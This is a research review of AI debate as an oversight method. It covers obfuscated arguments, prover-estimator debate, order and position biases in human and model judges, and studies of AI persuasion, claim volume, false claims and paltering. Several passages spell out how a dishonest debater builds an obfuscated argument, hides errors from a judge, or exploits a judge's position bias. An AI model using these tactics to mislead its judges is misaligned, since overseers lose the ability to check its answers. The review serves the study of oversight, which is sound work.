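4. After six rounds, the honest debater has a one-in-a-million chance of still being on the trail of the factor, and the ranges are still far too large to search. By the time the debate reaches a claim small enough for the judge to check, that claim is almost certainly true.

The honest debater can truthfully object that a step in the dishonest argument must be wrong. But its own case depends on a mathematical proof that the fast test works, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection to that proof. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, a debater who vouches for it and another who insists there is a mistake somewhere. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one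 flaw, checking 100 steps at random will find the flaw only one time in ten.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of $N$. Their physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied.

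Their recipe starts with the answer the debater has to defend. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and should help support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues for the subclaim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the argument will soon contain several substantial falsehoods, but an opponent who doesn't know which subclaims are false can only say that each might be.

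Judges can't solve the problem by rejecting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that each had around 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims all being true, a judge who is 99% sure of each claim should be only 74% sure of the conclusion, and a judge who is 96% sure of each should be only 29% sure. An expert may have good reason to be confident in an answer but no argument for it that a layperson could check in a reasonable time.

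### Making the arguer find the error

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The safety case requires, among other things, a form of debate that avoids obfuscated arguments, and prover-estimator debate is the leading attempt to provide one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) present it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where the opponent does not have to find the flaw in an argument.

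One debater, the prover, still divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probabilities that the subclaims are true, separately and in combination. The prover then has to pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round the judge checks a small claim directly. In each round, the prover's reward depends on how far off the estimator's probability was and whether the prover was right about the direction of the error. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

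In the example with $N$, the estimator can treat exactly one of the ten claims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is then 90% likely to be true, while the conclusion that $N$ is prime is certainly false. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low. If the debate revealed the truth about that range, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. To do better, it would need some information about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can produce probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth well enough to profit.

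An honest prover has the opposite problem, since an estimator could undermine a true conclusion by being slightly too pessimistic about every step. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims, and let $z'$ be answers of which each has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. If $M$ is the rule that combines the answers into a conclusion, the argument is $\rho$-stable when

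$$\Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the prover claims that a majority do. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so $\rho = 4$ no matter how many studies there are. If a conclusion depends on all $q$ steps being right, a single error overturns it, so $\rho = q$.

With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest prover can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. A prover that answers only a fraction of the questions correctly can be limited to about that fraction of this amount, so honesty earns more, but only slightly. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal. If each level has ten subclaims that must all be true, it needs on the order of 100,000 debates, which is no better than choosing subclaims at random. The bound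 on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

The prover must also know the answers to its own subclaims, and the two debaters must have similar knowledge. Irving acknowledges, in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's general-audience summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator cannot defend against. Systematic errors by the human judge remain an open problem. The original definition of stability led to a mistake in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version of the paper corrects.

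In the same discussion, Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that prover-estimator debate does not solve her original examples. She wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest arguments that are just as long and fragile. The procedure rejects both, so it protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but can also reject an answer that both debaters know is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where every step matters, and keep their procedure for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

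### Which of these errors training could reach

A judge who meets a difficult argument may be impressed by it, give up on it, or try to check it and fail. Training could easily teach an arguer to impress judges, because mentioning brain scans or adding an equation takes almost no effort, and the judge has to read the argument only once for the effect to occur. How consistently this works depends on the judge, since raters without specialist knowledge would tend to reward the habit, while specialists would discourage it, at least in their own field. Needlessly difficult wording is less promising because people often dislike it, although a reward model that overvalues jargon could still encourage it.

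An arguer earns reward by making a judge stop trying to follow the argument only if the judge then decides in a way that favours the arguer. A judge who accepts whatever they can't refute would reward complexity on every hard question. But if a judge relies on a model's reputation instead, and both answers come from the same model, being hard to follow gives neither answer an advantage.

An arguer can exploit a judge who can't check its argument, even if the judge has no bias. When the arguer's answer is wrong, anything that hides the error raises its reward, whatever the subject and however careful the judge. Hiding an error is also often easier than finding the right answer to a hard question, so hiding errors meets all four conditions. Models already write long derivations with a mistake in the middle, which training could amplify, and models trained on approval have produced programs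 that are harder to check.

Defending a full obfuscated argument over many rounds takes more skill. The people in Barnes and Christiano's debates learned to do it, but that does not show that a model would learn it from training. Irving wrote in 2025 that later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too weak to detect the problem, so it is not very reassuring that they did not find it. More knowledgeable judges would be harder to impress with irrelevant science, but they may not do much better against an obfuscated argument, since the honest debater in the example with $N$ knew the right answer and still could not find the flaw.

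## Does it matter who speaks first or last?

A primacy effect occurs when earlier information influences a judgment more than later information, and a recency effect occurs when later information has more influence. The psychologist Carl Hovland's group at Yale published a book about these effects in 1957. According to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many early studies found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither, so later researchers looked for the conditions that produce each.

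### Forgetting, thinking and adjusting

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell proposed in 1959 that forgetting explains much of the pattern. They had people act as jurors and take in one side's case, then the other's. When a week separated the two cases and people decided right after the second, the second had more influence, presumably because people had forgotten much of the first. When people took in both cases in one sitting and decided a week later, the first had more influence. Neither case had a clear advantage when there was no delay, which is the situation of most judges of AI debates, who read everything and decide immediately.

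Whether the first or last message has the advantage also seems to depend on how hard people think. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, varied the order of two opposing messages and how much the topic concerned the reader. Readers with a reason to think hard gave more weight to the first message, and the rest gave more weight to the second. Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*, propose that people draw conclusions from what they read first and interpret later points to fit. If so, careful reading may protect a judge from some cues but give the opening speaker an advantage.

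The most detailed account is Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model of 1992. In this model, a piece of evidence moves a belief in proportion to how much room the belief has to move, as Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, explain. Let $S$ be the current belief, from 0 to 1, and let $s$ be the strength of the new evidence, also from 0 to 1. If we leave out two constants for a person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence, the rule is

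$$S_{\text{new}} = S + s\,(1-S) \ \text{ for supporting evidence,} \qquad S_{\text{new}} = S - s\,S \ \text{ for opposing evidence.}$$

Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and hears two arguments of strength 0.6, one on each side. If the supporting argument comes first, belief rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If the opposing argument comes first, belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The last speaker wins in both cases, because the first argument leaves more room to move the judge back. The difference between the two final beliefs is always the product of the two strengths, here 0.36, wherever the judge started. Two arguments of strength 0.2 would produce a difference of 0.04. A judge who followed the rules of probability would show no difference, since multiplying the odds by two factors gives the same result in either order.

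*Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) notes that the model also predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. Another early test, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), found a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and it was larger when the two pieces of evidence differed more in value. Training people to understand the task did not remove it.

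This rule describes people who update after every item. For people who give one judgment at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy in short, simple tasks and recency in complex ones, where people still update as they go because remembering everything is too demanding.

### The last word in mock trials

Mock trials resemble debates because two sides argue for opposite verdicts. In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017), 332 people read about an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. Each person saw the same evidence, one piece at a time, and could not go back. People who saw the incriminating evidence last were about 25 percentage points more likely to convict than people who saw the exculpatory evidence last. That corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.26, well above the typical persuasion effect of 0.10.

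Some participants also gave a provisional verdict halfway through. About 60% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards conviction, compared with 12% of those who had seen only exculpating evidence. By the end, those who saw the incriminating evidence first put the probability of guilt at 53%, and those who saw it last put it at 64%, so committing to an early view did not make the first evidence more influential than the last.

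Another mock trial suggests that this effect depends on when judges give their judgments. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Those who gave a judgment after each piece finished with an average probability of guilt of 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who gave a judgment only after each side's full set showed no reliable difference. In a follow-up with 93 people, the order effect also disappeared when the second side presented all its evidence at once.

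Asking people for judgments along the way can't fully explain the recency effect, because Engel and colleagues found it even among people who gave no judgment until the end. Still, a debate organiser who asks the judge for a new probability after every speech may be adding a bias towards the last speaker.

Order affects beliefs about guilt more reliably than it affects verdicts. In *Law and order effects*, 407 law students rated guilt as more likely when the incriminating evidence came late, but the order did not change how often they convicted. In an earlier experiment by Engel and colleagues with 221 people, the order changed the estimated probability of guilt but had no statistically significant direct effect on verdicts. Several of the older mock trials they review found that earlier evidence had more influence. In recent experiments the last speaker mostly has the advantage, but the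 older results make it hard to predict who would benefit in a new setting.

### Scores that rise through a sequence

Later performers in judged contests tend to score higher. *Save the last dance for me* found this in figure skating and in the Eurovision Song Contest, whether judges scored each song immediately or waited until the end. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (2017) describes the same pattern in music competitions that drew the order at random, so it can't be explained there by organisers putting the favourites last.

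One explanation is that judges avoid extreme scores early on, when they do not yet know how good the rest will be, so the best performers lose the most by going early. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) reports that gymnastics coaches exploit this by sending their best gymnast out last. More elaborate voting rules may not prevent order effects. In *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making*, Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025) had students rank eight landscape photographs twice in different orders and found that order affected some voting methods, though inconsistently. Their groups had only 11 to 19 members.

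*Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports an experiment in which people's ratings of randomly ordered short stories also rose over two weeks. The same drift might occur when raters score chatbot answers one by one, but it affects side-by-side comparisons less because raters judge both answers at about the same time.

When the texts are arguments, the order effect also depends on which side comes first. Burns and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 299 people read one argument for a change in behaviour and one against it. Reading the argument against first affected how people responded to the argument in favour more than reading the argument in favour first affected how they responded to the argument against. In a debate between a proposer and a critic, the critic might therefore lose less by speaking first. As in Qiao and Lagnado's trials, asking people for a rating between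 the two arguments reduced the influence of the first.

### When models debate in turn

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested speaking order with language models. Four models debated one another on 145 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's speech for the current round while writing. In sequential debates, the second debater read the first's new speech before replying.

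Each of the six pairs of models had 290 sequential debates, with each model opening half of them. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 and would win 162 or more (about 56%) only around one time in forty. In five pairs, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest debater against the weakest. If o3 usually won whether it spoke first or second, the second debater would win about half the time, which could hide an order effect.

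Over three rounds, the second debater could answer three of its opponent's speeches, while the first could answer only two. A judge who sides with the second debater because its extra reply exposed a real mistake is using relevant information. Preferring the second debater is a persuasion effect only if the judge would favour the last text whatever it contained.

Carro and colleagues could not isolate the effect of position in sequential debates, because swapping the printed order would have put replies before the speeches they answered. The swap is possible in simultaneous debates, where speeches from the same round do not refer to each other. If it changes the verdict, the judge must be responding to position.

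Part of the second debater's advantage may also have come from having the easier side. Before each sequential debate, one model chose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it. Models tended to switch to the described judge's side, although the actual judge had been told to be objective. If the model that chose also spoke first, as the procedure suggests, it was often arguing against its own earlier view, and Carro and colleagues found that models were less persuasive when they did this.

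### Position bias in language-model judges

When a language model compares two finished texts, neither can reply to the other, so any effect of their order is a bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, using summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. They kept the summaries to similar lengths and showed each pair to four judges in both orders. If a judge picks the summary in the same position both times, its choice has switched from one summary to the other. This happened for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b in its more consistent layout, and for 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1 in its less consistent one.

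The favoured position depended on the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary printed next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before the pair and the second when it came after. DeepSeek's reversals in the article-first layout favoured the first summary by about 52 to 1. Including the pairs it judged consistently, the first summary won about 76% of its comparisons in that layout. That is an effect size of about *r* = 0.44, larger than the average effect of any of the 30 choices in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review.

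The summaries in each pair were close paraphrases, however, so the judges may have had little besides order to go on. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), likewise describes position bias as strongest when the answers are close in quality. The bias also varies greatly between judges. In the *BayesJudge* (2026) comparisons where swapping the order changed the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second text both times in 794 cases and the first text both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, choosing the second text both times in 68 cases and the first in 38.

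Order can matter even when a judge sees only one answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the options in a scoring rubric biases model judges.

Developers can reduce these biases. When Zarei and colleagues let judges declare a tie and made them reflect on separate criteria before deciding, disagreement between their verdicts in the two orders fell by 44 to 65%. Other methods reward a judge during training for giving the same verdict in both orders. *DIAL* (2026) estimates each judge's order effect statistically and separates it from the judge's preference between the answers.

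### What an arguer can do with its slot

A trained arguer usually can't choose its slot, so it can't learn to take the favoured one. Even a very large position bias may have no effect on what it learns. Suppose every answer in the second slot scores higher by a constant $c$. In the amplification formula, this multiplies the probability of each possible answer by the same factor, $e^{c/\beta}$, which the term $Z(x)$ cancels, so the bonus does not favour any way of writing.

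Order bias can still do harm, because a judge that picks the second answer almost regardless of content gives the training algorithm little information about which answers are better. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the advantage of position but cannot recover what the judge failed to notice. If a judge picks a different answer on 53% of pairs when the order is swapped, it gives a usable preference on only 47%.

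An arguer that knows its slot can still adapt to it. A speaker in the favoured position might gain by making its answer hard to distinguish from a better opponent's, because position counts for most when the judge sees little difference. Nobody in these experiments trained a model to do this. A last speaker has a simpler option, which is to save its most doubtful claim for the closing speech, when the opponent can no longer answer it. That would mislead even a judge with no recency bias. (The advantage that a replying critic gains in training belongs with the debate experiments below.)

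The first speaker can adapt too, by answering objections before the opponent raises them. Engel and colleagues describe a 1962 mock trial by Chester Insko in which each side either presented only its own case or also dealt with the other side's evidence. The second speaker had the advantage when only the second speaker dealt with the opposing evidence. The first speaker had the advantage when only the first speaker did so and the jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute. Both results may reflect a preference for the speaker who addresses both sides, rather than separate recency and primacy effects. An arguer could learn to exploit that preference when speaking first or second, though the evidence is a single old experiment.

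Any arguer can also choose the order of points within its own text, but it is unclear from the evidence where the strongest point should go. Engel and colleagues review a 1982 mock trial that produced more guilty verdicts when the strongest witness statements came first, and one from 2005 in which incriminating evidence had the most influence late in the trial. The belief-adjustment model predicts that the order of points in a one-sided text should make no difference to a reader who updates after each point, because all the points push the same way.

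A particular judge may still have a consistent preference that training can find. A rater with three minutes to read a long answer may never reach the end, which would reward putting the best point first. Language models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle, according to work cited by Zarei and colleagues. If the judge is a language model with this tendency, an arguer could put its strongest evidence at either end and the step most likely to be wrong in the middle. Randomising which side goes first would not prevent this, because the points within each answer stay in the same order. A developer could test for the effect by shuffling independent points within an answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

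## Do more claims persuade more, even when some are false?

In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave people messages with either three or nine arguments. People who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with the nine-argument messages, according to *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985).

A language model can make far more than nine claims. Recent experiments on persuasive AI measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, and some models average more than 30. Models that make more claims have generally changed people's opinions more, even when many of the claims were wrong.

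### Picking the reply that changes minds

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. It reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive chat.

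The researchers then used 56,283 conversations to fit a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how much a person's opinion would move based on the conversation up to a given point. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment) and sent the one with the largest predicted opinion change.

With two open models from the Llama family, this selection added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect and 1.15 claims per conversation. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, with no measurable gain in the second experiment and gains of 0.80 points and 0.32 claims in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for the reward model's choice among them to make much difference. Training the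 open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

This is the most direct evidence of how replies change when they are selected to persuade people. The reward came from measured changes in opinion rather than raters' preferences, and the researchers tested the selected replies on new participants. They did not build the reward model to favor claims, but it selected replies that contained more of them. The share of accurate claims also fell by 2.22 percentage points.

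The extra claims probably explain only part of the gain. Elsewhere in the study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion, and at that rate the 1.15 extra claims would account for 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough, because an extra claim may add more when a model starts out making few. Still, the reward model was probably also selecting for something else, perhaps how well a reply answered what the person had just said.

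The method falls short of full reinforcement learning because it only chose among the persuader's replies and never changed the persuader's parameters. Suppose 5% of a model's candidate replies contain an invented statistic, and the reward model always ranks those replies first. The chance that at least one of 12 candidates contains such a statistic is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%, so no more than about 46% of the chosen replies can contain one. The amplification formula does not include this limit.

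The reward model also compared only replies written under the same instructions, so it could not favour one overall strategy over another. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think they have probably underestimated what this kind of selection can do. Picking from 12 or 20 candidates also doesn't show what happens under the much stronger optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied.

Other researchers have trained persuaders with full reinforcement learning, but with a language model as the listener. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to persuade an 8-billion-parameter one, and also became better at persuading two models it had not trained against. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader with a reward after every turn, calculated from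 the simulated listener's internal probabilities. These experiments show that the training works, but not which habits a persuader would learn from human listeners.

### Facts against stories and values

The 2025 study also randomly gave each model one of eight instructions:

- **Information:** present a lot of facts and evidence.
- **Storytelling:** use personal experiences and narratives.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree.
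- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the listener's own values.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the listener's views before arguing.
- **Debate:** use techniques from parliamentary debates.
- **Mega:** choose freely among all of the above.
- **Plain:** be as persuasive as possible.

The information strategy worked best, shifting opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The next best strategy beat the plain instruction by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain instruction, although both come from research on how to change people's minds.

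Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The disagreement may matter little for a trained arguer, which usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

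Instructions that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few instructions to compare, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Claim density accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the combinations of model, training, instruction and personalisation the researchers tested, and 75% among only the models that had been through a developer's own training.

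Information is less effective at getting people to act than at changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the information instruction was among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions about the petition but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did. A judge's verdict seems closer to the opinion measure, because the judge only has to decide what is right.

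### What happens to accuracy

In the 2025 study, GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated how accurate each one was. Its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not.

The most persuasive combinations were less accurate. With the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's later training, which the researchers could not see in detail.

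Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick out the conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Accurate claims therefore roughly tripled, from about 5 to 16 per conversation, while inaccurate ones rose from about 1 to between 6 and 7.

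This could mean that false claims are more persuasive, or that models make more false claims when they try to make more claims overall. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, favours the second explanation. It suggests that a model eventually runs out of facts it can reliably recall and starts to use weaker material.

To test this, the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to reveal much about how well falsehoods persuade. A more informative test compared conditions with similar numbers of claims. Those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive, which suggests that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one.

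Newer models seem to make more claims without any special training. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the 2025 study's persuasion prompt and 60 of its issues with a more recent model. The model averaged 2.01 claims per message, up from 0.70. The researchers think the newer model is the most likely reason for the increase, although they did not compare the two models directly.

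### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with champion debaters to find out whether AI persuades better than the best human persuaders, and if so, why. The four experiments included 18,978 text conversations, and in the three about political opinions, the researchers gave every model the information instruction. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. Most of this effect had faded when the researchers surveyed people again months later.

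Two interventions tested where the advantage came from. First, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how well each of their conversations had gone, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

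Second, the researchers made the AI's replies shorter and slower. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the constrained condition, they averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds, much like the debaters' replies. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

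The average number of claims also predicted persuasiveness across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. Its logarithm accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, or 75% when the researchers counted only accurate claims. Emphatic wording did not explain the AI's lead.

Listeners hardly noticed the inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. If judges are similar, their impressions of an arguer's honesty would do almost nothing to discourage it from inventing facts.

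### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims predicts persuasion, and their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might raise the chance that one of them convinces a particular listener. Or listeners might take the number itself as a sign of a strong case, as in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment.

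These explanations imply different strategies for a trained arguer. If the number of claims itself persuades listeners, padding an answer with irrelevant facts should earn reward. If each listener responds to one or two particular arguments, irrelevant facts are useless, and the arguer should cover as many different objections as possible. An arguer that knew which argument would work on a listener could make only that one.

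None of these experiments varied only the number of claims. Slowing the AI down also changed the length and speed of its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long, rapid messages may also give people less chance to think of counterarguments. When they included both the number of claims and the number of words in a statistical model, the number of claims predicted persuasion better, but this is still a correlation.

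Judging by the average length and number of replies, the constrained AI made roughly one claim every 30 words, while the unconstrained AI made one every 50. The constrained AI was still less persuasive, so the concentration of claims is not what matters. The term "claim density" is therefore slightly misleading, because it refers to a measure of volume.

The debaters' results also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Their increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their claims well, or persuaded in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

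*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to testing whether more claims persuade more. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which tried to change their minds. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by 3.8. Its replies still called the theory false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling.

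Another version had instructions to be as brief as possible while still persuading. It used about half as many words (588 instead of 1,226) and a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), and it lowered belief by 13.8 points. After adjusting for people's initial beliefs, the short version lowered belief by 2.7 points more than the standard one (95% credible interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more).

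The earlier results roughly predict how much persuasion the shorter version should lose if the number of claims is decisive. At 0.30 points per claim, removing 8.5 claims should reduce persuasion by about 2.6 points, which is outside that interval. If each doubling of claims instead adds a constant amount, as the logarithm implies, the difference between the constrained and unconstrained AI puts that amount at about 2.6 points. The shorter version should then lose about 1.5 points, which is at the very edge of the interval. Beliefs about conspiracies and opinions on policy may not respond in the same way, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. But the result fits better with people needing the right counterevidence than with people being persuaded by the number of claims.

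A single message can have much of the effect of a conversation. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, one tailored message was about 79% as persuasive as a conversation. In the 2025 study of political opinions, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, so the message had about two-thirds of their effect. A judge who reads only one answer is therefore still exposed to this kind of persuasion.

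### Does the truth have an advantage?

An arguer defending a true answer should have better evidence to choose from, so true answers should be easier to defend than false ones if listeners recognise good evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to lie. The researchers fact-checked the theories and judged 91% of them false.

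The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. It leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
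| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When allowed to lie, the models were about as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. In the first experiment, participants also rated the model that argued for the theory as making stronger arguments and giving them more new information. But large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory, with shifts of at least 40 points in 16% of people, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. An immediate correction left people who had heard the case for their theory less convinced of it than when they started.

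Telling the model to be accurate cut its success at promoting the theories by about two-thirds and made no significant difference to its success at debunking them. Part of the drop came from the conversations, about 15% of those in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, where it failed to do so, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the effect standard GPT-4o had without the instruction.

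The remaining 64% came mostly from true statements. The model could stress suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a persuader could truthfully describe a secret government experiment from decades ago and let the listener conclude that something similar is happening now. Checking each statement would not expose this, because the error is in the listener's conclusion.

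The accuracy results seem to conflict with the finding that a false claim persuades no better than a true one. The conflict largely disappears if false claims help because a persuader can always invent them. On most questions of British policy, both sides have plenty of true facts to cite, so a persuader gains little by inventing more. Someone defending a false theory has fewer true facts and can add invented ones. The table gives no sign that a model already free to invent claims becomes more persuasive by telling more lies. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three models in the last experiment and was the most successful at promoting the theories, although the models differ in many other ways.

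GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can prevent much of this. When instructed to promote the theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points on average. But this model was not rewarded for winning. Training an arguer to convince a judge could erode this restraint if inventing evidence wins more often.

How much being right helps an arguer persuade seems to depend on what the listener already knows. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions with right answers, mainly about physics, probability and logic, and then discuss some of them with a model instructed to defend a particular answer. On the questions students had been least sure about, the model was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. The first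 question each student discussed was one they had felt very sure about. When the model disagreed with them on that question, it changed their answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong.

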